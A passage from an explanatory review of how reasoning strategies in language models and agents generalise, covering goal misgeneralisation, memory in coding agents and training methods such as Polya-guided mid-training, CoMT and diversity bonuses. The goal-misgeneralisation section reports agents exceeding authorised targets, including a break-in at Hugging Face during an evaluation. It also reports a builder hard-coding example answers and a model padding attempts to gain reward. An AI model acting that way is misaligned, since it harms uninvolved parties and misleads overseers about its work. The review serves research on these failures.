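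*Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a study of memory in coding agents, suggests that harm from memory is rare in ordinary use. It found 383 runs in which the agent used its memory beneficially and 16 in which it used it harmfully. Of the 87 runs that failed on tasks the agent had solved in all four attempts without memory, only one contained harmful use. The benefits were modest too, since 260 of the 383 runs were on tasks the agent always solved without memory. These figures are compatible with Xu and colleagues' results, because their experiment measured the effects of tool changes by including one in every out-of-date run and didn't estimate how often tools change.

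*Experience Rot* used small, artificial services and ran six models, not including Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, in the same simple loop. But real interfaces have the kind of inconsistency that causes the problem. In the to-do service Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and priority 4 is the highest in others.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong aim

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far end of the level during training, so reaching the end earned the same reward as reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it headed for the end and often ignored the coin.

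In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues emphasise that this can happen even when the reward is correct. In specification gaming, by contrast, the reward itself favours something its designers didn't want. In one of their examples, a language model's prompt contained sums with two unknowns, and in each the model had to ask for the missing values. When given a sum with no unknowns, the model still asked a question, such as "What's 6?"

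A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent's reward favoured the intended aim, its skill survived the shift, and its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of something else. Studies of current agents give good evidence of visible loss of skill and of unnoticed failure, but none clearly shows a failure that meets all three conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the agents' skill did not survive the shift.

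The memory study is harder to classify. The agents' information about the tool was out of date, and there is no sign that their aim had changed. They could have learned to aim for an accepted request instead of a correct calendar, since the two had always coincided. But agents that looked at the stored meeting nearly always corrected it, which they would have had little reason to do if they were aiming only for acceptance.

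In *AgentSWE*, one builder wrote the answers to its two example cases directly into the code. This can be described as specification gaming at least as easily as pursuit of the wrong aim, because the builder's feedback scored only those examples. Lack of skill explains many of the other cases. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten feature tasks, the agent received feedback identifying a requirement it was violating, but the version it delivered still violated that requirement on unseen cases.

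The most suggestive figures are for agents that go beyond what they have permission to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent that crosses such a boundary is still acting competently, and it can harm people who have nothing to do with the task. But whether its aim misgeneralised depends on the training rewards, which OpenAI doesn't publish. If training rewarded finishing the task and never penalised going out of bounds, then GPT-5.6 Sol learned to do what was rewarded, and its behaviour isn't misgeneralisation. GPT-6 Astra's result comes from a single test by its developer,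 so it can't show how the model behaves in other situations.

Barzdukas and colleagues built models that behaved differently outside training even though the reward was correct. To find the same thing in a commercial agent, researchers would need access to its training tasks and rewards.

### Fewer failures, or failures that nobody tests for?

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores supports the view that broader training makes these failures less common. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, and in the process it translated tasks into algebra and derived equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do. ARC Prize attributes the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. Broader training may work as it did in Raventós and colleagues' small transformers, which switched to a general method once they had trained on enough different tasks.

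The other view is that developers train on whatever the benchmarks test, and the failures then show up in cases the benchmarks don't cover. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could have trained on similar puzzles without using the real ones, though The Decoder has no evidence that it did. If it did, new games in the same format would be much closer to Opus 5's training than to Opus 4.7's.

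Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, somewhat support this second view. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with two other models, and improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. A model that starts from strong expectations would do well on the conventional puzzle and badly on the unusual one, so this may be a milder form of the Breakout mistake.

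Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize doubts that the two puzzles show that much. He argues that the conventional puzzle may not test novelty, and that a low score on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve more broadly on Witness, but by much less. He expects progress on interactive puzzles to resemble progress in coding, where models first mastered a few simple benchmarks and then a much wider range of work as researchers added harder and stranger problems.

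On that account, both views are partly right. Each round of testing and training removes some failures, and the remaining ones occur in situations the tests haven't covered. The Witness results favour this middle position, but they come from one private benchmark, and the result for the unusual combination of rules comes from a single game.

Making failures rarer may not reduce harm in proportion. Suppose an agent fails 300 tasks out of 1,000 and its user catches 290 of the failures, leaving 10. A better agent fails only 30, but in unusual cases where the result looks fine. The user, who has come to trust the agent, catches 10 of these, leaving 20, twice as many as before. These numbers are invented, but Xu and colleagues found a similar decline in checking among agents themselves. As the number of earlier successes rose from one to ten, the share of runs in which an agent consulted the documentation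 fell from 4% to zero.

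## What makes learned strategies hold up better?

Two remedies from earlier sections worked in small experiments. One added puzzles with a single solution to the training set, and the other hid irrelevant text from each step of a calculation. Other researchers have shown models several ways to solve each problem, taught them plans without the arithmetic, or rewarded varied solutions. These methods usually raise scores on tests outside the training data by a few points. But most of these tests are other mathematics benchmarks or multiple-choice questions, and few of the studies checked which strategies the models used on them.

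### Several solutions to every problem

Reinforcement learning can make a strategy common only if the model already tries it sometimes. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a stage of fine-tuning, called mid-training, before reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model learns many ways to solve each problem, taken from the mathematician George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*. These include working backward, introducing an extra quantity, and splitting a problem into simpler ones.

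1. The researchers describe one approach to the model, show it four worked examples, and have it write 128 solutions to a problem in that way.
2. A program discards the solutions with wrong answers. A reward model then picks the one that follows the approach most closely.
3. They repeat this for up to 64 approaches on each of 7,112 grade-school problems from GSM8K.
4. They fine-tune the same model on the chosen solutions, then train it with GRPO.

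A short calculation suggests why this might help. Suppose the model is about to write the token that sets its approach. One update with learning rate η and advantage *A* changes the probability of the sampled token by roughly

$$\Delta\pi \approx \begin{cases}\eta A\,\epsilon^2 & \text{if one token has probability } 1-\epsilon\\[1mm] \eta A\,\dfrac{1}{N}\left(1-\dfrac{1}{N}\right) & \text{if } N \text{ tokens are equally likely}\end{cases}$$

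If the model starts the same way 99% of the time, the factor multiplying η*A* is 0.0001. With four equally likely openings, it is 0.19, nearly 2,000 times as large. When an attempt fails, its opening becomes less likely, and most of the lost probability goes to the other common openings. A model with several common openings can therefore switch after a failure, while a model with only one barely changes. RRV and colleagues also use this result to explain why their models learn to combine approaches in one answer, but moving probability between openings doesn't by itself lead a model to combine them.

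The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and six sets of competition math problems. With 64 tries per problem, the model solved 46.3% on average before any further training and 44.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Mid-training it on 16 approaches first raised the average to 47.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.1%, so mid-training helped mainly by preventing a loss. It also helped somewhat with fewer tries. On MATH-500 with two tries, mid-training on 32 approaches before reinforcement learning raised the score from 56.5% to 59.7%, compared with reinforcement learning alone.

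More approaches didn't always help. RRV and colleagues suspect that 16 approaches did best on some benchmarks because GRPO sampled attempts in groups of 16, enough for one group to include most of the approaches. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and groups of eight attempts, eight approaches did as well as or better than larger numbers.

Two control experiments help explain the gain. With the total fixed at 7,408 training solutions, training on 16 approaches to each of 463 problems worked about 7% better, in relative terms, than training on one solution to each of 7,408 problems. But when the researchers used varied solutions with wrong answers, the model scored lower than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on all six benchmarks.

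In the same study, GPT-4o-mini judged one solution to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 from before reinforcement learning and one from after. It found more than one of Pólya's approaches in 7 of the earlier solutions and 17 of the later ones. This suggests that the trained model had learned to combine approaches, although longer solutions would also give the judge more chances to find a second one.

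The tests outside mathematics used code and MuSR, a set of long stories with questions that take several steps of reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64 approaches, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 41.8 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 50.5 | 53.2 | 57.4 |
| MuSR, object placements | 45.3 | 46.2 | 46.0 |
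| MuSR, team allocations | 25.7 | 23.5 | 38.6 |

Both trained versions had reinforcement learning on programming problems, so code was not new to them when they were tested on HumanEval. MuSR is a new type of problem, and the gain on its team allocation questions is large, at 15 points. However, those questions have three options, so guessing would score 33%, and the untrained model and the ordinary one both scored below that. This suggests that many of their answers were in a form the scoring program didn't accept, and some of the gain could come from fixing the format. The judge didn't read any MuSR answers, so it is unclear whether Pólya's approaches contributed to the improvement.

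### Plans without the numbers

Pólya-guided solutions contain both the plan and the arithmetic. In *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, Wang and Zhang (2026) remove the arithmetic from the first stage of training. In their method, Chain-of-Meta-Thought (CoMT), a larger model describes how to solve each problem using variable names instead of numbers, and the smaller model learns to write such descriptions.

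In one GSM8K problem, a worker earns 5% of a $50,000 pension for each year she works after her first 20. An abstract plan would be to subtract the qualifying period from the years worked, multiply the result by the yearly percentage, and apply that percentage to the full pension. If she leaves after 30 years, these steps give 10 years, 50% and $25,000. A conventionally trained model treated the 5% as an additional payment and answered $550,000.

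The second stage is reinforcement learning on complete solutions, with an extra reward for well-placed confidence. The program finds the calculated number the model was least certain about. Confidence in that number raises the reward by up to 0.1 if the final answer is right and lowers it by up to 0.3 if the answer is wrong.

The results below are averages over four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the later version of the paper. The "outside" column covers five other sets of arithmetic word problems. (SVAMP is in both columns because the models in the outside tests trained only on GSM8K.)

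| Method | GSM8K and SVAMP | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| No training, but solved examples in the prompt | 87.9% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 83.5% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning on abstract plans (CoMT) | 87.4% | 79.2% |
| Full solutions, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.6% | 77.5% |
| CoMT, then reinforcement learning with the confidence reward | 90.7% | 81.4% |

The complete method beats conventional training by 2.1 points in distribution and 3.9 points out of distribution. In an ablation that uses abstract plans with ordinary reinforcement learning, the out-of-distribution average is 80.0%, so the plans account for about 2.4 points of the out-of-distribution gain and the confidence reward for about 1.4.

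But CoMT's advantage may come largely from damaging the models less than fine-tuning on full solutions does, rather than from teaching them general strategies. Untrained models with a few solved examples in their prompts (the first row of the table) did slightly better than models trained on abstract plans, both in and out of distribution. Models fine-tuned on full solutions did much worse than the untrained ones. CoMT trained the models to write plans in response to one prompt, but they were tested with a different one, "Let's think step by step", so the training may have left their usual way of solving problems mostly intact.

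Wang and Zhang ruled out shorter text as the explanation. They trained two models on solutions that kept the numbers but were as short as the abstract plans, and CoMT beat these by 7.5 and 3.8 points on GSM8K. The complete method also gained an average of 3.0 to 3.7 points across three harder mathematics benchmarks, but the length comparison wasn't run on them, so it doesn't show whether abstraction caused those gains. None of the tests used problems outside mathematics.

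### Rewards for varied solutions

Ordinary RLVR gives every correct attempt the same reward, even if it repeats the solution in other attempts. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVER, a method that adds a bonus for correct attempts that differ from the others at the same problem. One version of the bonus is larger when an attempt shares fewer word sequences with the others. Another uses the fraction of an attempt's formulas that appear in no other attempt, so an attempt with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4. The bonus is capped, and its weight declines during training.

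Restricting the bonus to right answers is important. When Hu and colleagues also gave it to wrong answers, the model learned to get more of it by writing much longer attempts, and test scores fell sharply. They offer a proof that the bonus cannot change which policies are best, but their own formula conflicts with this. Over a complete attempt, the bonus adds up to a reward for the diversity of the final text, so a varied right answer receives more than a repetitive one. The usual proof for bonuses of this kind requires that reward to be zero at the end.

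On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DIVER with both measures of variety averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for GRPO. On three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, which are far from the mathematics in training, DIVER scored 58.8% and GRPO 55.2%. The untrained model got only 12.2% on one of these sets, GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, so much of the improvement from any training there may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. Comparing DIVER with GRPO is fairer than comparing it with the untrained model, because GRPO learned this too. DIVER's lead also depends on how it measures variety. When it measured only the variety of formulas, it scored 36.2% on GPQA, the same as GRPO. On three other models, the gains were between 1.3 and 1.9 points, both inside and outside mathematics.

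Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, train a model to consider varied approaches within a single attempt. The model lists up to five short solution outlines, selects one, and works through it. Before reinforcement learning, it learns this format from 83,279 examples written by a much larger model. The researchers kept an example only if its answer was right and its selected outline was the one that most often led a small model to the right answer.

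The reward for each attempt in the reinforcement learning stage is

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{acc}} + \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{acc}}=1]\;w_t\,d \;+\; \frac{\bar r_{\text{acc}}}{k}$$

Here *r*<sub>fmt</sub> is 0.1 if the attempt has the right format, and *r*<sub>acc</sub> is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The third term rewards variety. It multiplies *d*, which measures how much the outlines differ in meaning, by a weight *w<sub>t</sub>*, and applies only to right answers. In the last term, *k* is the rank of the selected outline when the model's confidence in each outline determines the order, and *r̄*<sub>acc</sub> is the share of right answers in the group. For training steps from 20 to 200, the weight is

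$$w_t = 0.5\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t-20}{180}\right)$$

At step 110, halfway through this period, the weight is 0.354. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem, all in the right format, and two are right. (The attempts are invented, and the actual training used eight per problem.)

| Attempt | Answer | *d* | *k* | Format | Accuracy | Variety | Confidence | Total | Advantage |
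|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.4 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.49 | +0.85 |
| B | Right | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 1.64 | +1.11 |
| C | Wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.76 |
| D | Wrong | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −1.21 |

Attempt A has much more varied outlines than B but scores lower because it selected the outline the model was second most confident in. B would still score higher at the end of training, when the weight on variety reaches 0.5. The formula therefore rewards the model for listing different approaches but also for selecting the one it finds most familiar. That could be a poor habit on unfamiliar problems, where the familiar approach may be wrong. On training problems, the researchers found that confidence was a reasonable guide to which outline worked best, with a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.67. They don't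 report the correlation on new types of problem.

Bonuses also have a side effect when every attempt is right. Under ordinary GRPO, the model learns nothing from such a group. But with bonuses, if four correct attempts have the same *k* and *d* values of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The two less varied attempts receive the same advantage as if they had been wrong. Reducing the weight on variety wouldn't change this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

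DIVER lowers its weight on variety over time, while Cao and colleagues raise theirs so that the model first learns to solve problems. The two schedules may not conflict, since one method encourages different attempts and the other encourages different outlines within an attempt. Without the schedule, Cao and colleagues' method scored 1.2 to 1.7 points lower on four tests.

Their reported gains are the largest of any method in this section. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method averaged 63.0% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for GRPO, and 60.0% across three tests of science and general knowledge, compared with 49.6%. Only part of the gain comes from rewarding variety. Removing that reward lowered scores by 3.1 to 4.6 points on the four tests in the ablation. The GRPO model also had no examples from the larger model, although a version that generated its own examples over several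 rounds did nearly as well.

The scoring rule also favours variety. Cao and colleagues count a question as solved if at least one of three answers is right. On GPQA, which has four options per question, random guessing would score 58% by this measure. GRPO scored 60.2% and their method scored 69.9%. A model that gave more varied answers would score higher even if each answer were no more likely to be right. The paper's main results don't include single-attempt scores.

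### Keeping several good moves

In mathematics, it is hard to tell useful variety from different wording. In a small board game, a program can list every best move, so researchers can measure variety directly. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, did this with Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants of the game. They sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game and measured the entropy of the choices. Entropy is 0 when the model always makes the same move and 2 bits when it divides its choices equally among four moves.

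Letting the model reason before it moved lowered the entropy of its moves in 21 of 24 comparisons. In the other three, the model already made nearly the same move every time. Accuracy rose substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe and changed little or fell in the other games, which suggests that reasoning did not generally reduce variety by eliminating bad moves. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a slight preference for one move and strengthens it while writing a justification.

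They then fine-tuned the model on positions with known best moves. One training set gave a single best move for each position, and another of the same size gave all of them. Training on single moves raised accuracy, but a model trained this way with reasoning almost always chose the same move, even where several were equally good. Much of the variety disappeared early in training, before accuracy was high. Training on all the best moves, with reasoning, gave similar accuracy on the training positions and kept much more variety. Without reasoning, models trained on all the best moves were often less accurate.

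The pattern was the same on 100 new positions in each game, where the model trained on all the best moves with reasoning had competitive accuracy and more variety. But new positions in a familiar game are a mild shift. A model loses nothing by always playing the same best move while the rules stay fixed. A second good move becomes valuable when a rule change makes the first one bad, and the experiment didn't change the rules. The results do support the argument for mid-training on several solutions, because a model that has kept several good moves has more for later reinforcement learning to build on.

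### How new were the test problems?

The table compares each method with a conventional version of the same training. RRV and colleagues allow 64 tries per mathematics problem, while Cao and colleagues allow three tries throughout, so the rows are not comparable with each other.

| Study | Closer to training | Further from training | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRV and colleagues, 64 approaches | 44.2% → 47.6% | 40.9% → 47.3% | Stories instead of mathematics (MuSR) |
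| Wang and Zhang | 88.6% → 90.7% | 77.5% → 81.4% | Other sets of arithmetic word problems |
| Hu and colleagues, both measures | 40.7% → 43.1% | 55.2% → 58.8% | Multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge |
| Cao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.7% → 63.0% | 49.6% → 60.0% | Science and general knowledge |
| Sha and colleagues, all best moves with reasoning | Similar accuracy, more variety | Competitive accuracy, more variety | New positions in the same games |

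In the first four rows, the gain is larger on tests further from the training problems. This counts against the worry that these methods merely fit those problems more closely. But Wang and Zhang's outside tests use the same type of problem as their training set. The science questions cover a new subject, but answering them depends heavily on what the model already knows. Only MuSR clearly requires a different kind of reasoning, and one of its three tasks showed no gain.

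None of these tests includes problems where the strategy learned in training fails and another works. Pang and Wang's experiment with one-solution puzzles comes closer. It is also better evidence about strategies than anything in the table, because they recorded both the model's score and how often it worked backward. However, the experiment covers only one model and one family of puzzles.

### A proposal for revising strategies

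All these methods try to improve how the model reasons before it starts a new problem. *Position: LLMs Need a Bayesian Meta-Reasoning Framework for More Robust and Generalizable Reasoning*, an ICML 2025 paper, proposes that the system should also revise its strategy as it works. The system would assess the task and its own abilities, monitor and evaluate its reasoning, change its approach when necessary, and apply lessons from one task to the next.

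This position paper argues for a design but doesn't test a complete system. Researchers have tested similar parts separately, such as the progress reports in Meta-Reasoner and the instructions that META-TTL learns across tasks. But neither system's results show that a system combining all the parts would handle unfamiliar problems.

As the seventh section explained, Bayesian revision can be slow when the starting probabilities come from a narrow training set. Suppose a selector gives a 99% probability to the idea that guessing will solve a puzzle and 1% to the idea that only derivation will. A batch of guesses fails 40% of the time if the first idea is right and 95% of the time if the second is. After three failed batches, the selector still gives derivation a probability of only 12%, and it takes six to pass 50%. With a starting probability of 20%, two failures would be enough. (These numbers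 are invented.)

### Testing a method before use

A useful test uses whole families of problems that were left out of training, because a familiar problem with different numbers or wording doesn't require a new strategy. The ALFWorld test of LaMer held out tasks that involved cooling objects, and Pang and Wang held out functions that change the length of a string. The family has to be left out of every stage of training. BNLearn, discussed in the fourth section, was not, because it had already appeared in the model's forecasting practice. For Pólya-guided training, a clean test would exclude the family from both mid-training and reinforcement learning.

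It also helps to change one thing at a time, as Lv and colleagues did with their agents' questions and tools. Wang and Zhang used GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in a word problem but keeps its structure, so a failure can't be due to the problem needing a new strategy. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 84.4% on this test, compared with 80.6% for conventional training. Moving from competition mathematics to GPQA, however, changes the subject, the knowledge required and the form of the answer all at once, so a change in the score is hard to explain.

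Tests should record the strategies a model uses as well as its scores. Wang and Zhang had GPT-4o sort the solutions to 50 versions of each GSM-Symbolic problem by strategy. Their Llama model used its most common strategy for a problem in about 88% of solutions, on average. This is a good check on whether new names and numbers distract a model, but a model that used the same unsuitable strategy on all 50 versions would score 100%. Detecting that also requires problems that look alike but need different strategies, like the two types in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' modular arithmetic. People should also check a sample of the labels by hand, as Pang and Wang did.

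Finally, the method should have to outperform the best fixed strategy with the same amount of compute. StyleBench, for example, reported results for every fixed style beside those of its selectors. For the training methods in this section, the equivalent comparison would be with a model trained on only one approach, with the same amount of data and reinforcement learning. RRV and colleagues' experiment with 7,408 solutions comes close, although the solutions in its single-solution version didn't all follow the same approach.

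The fixed strategy that is best in training may not be best after a shift, so a test should report results for both the one that was best in training and the one that is best after the shift. In the first section's worked example, the imperfect selector did much better than always using the strategy that was best in training, but only slightly better than always using the other one.
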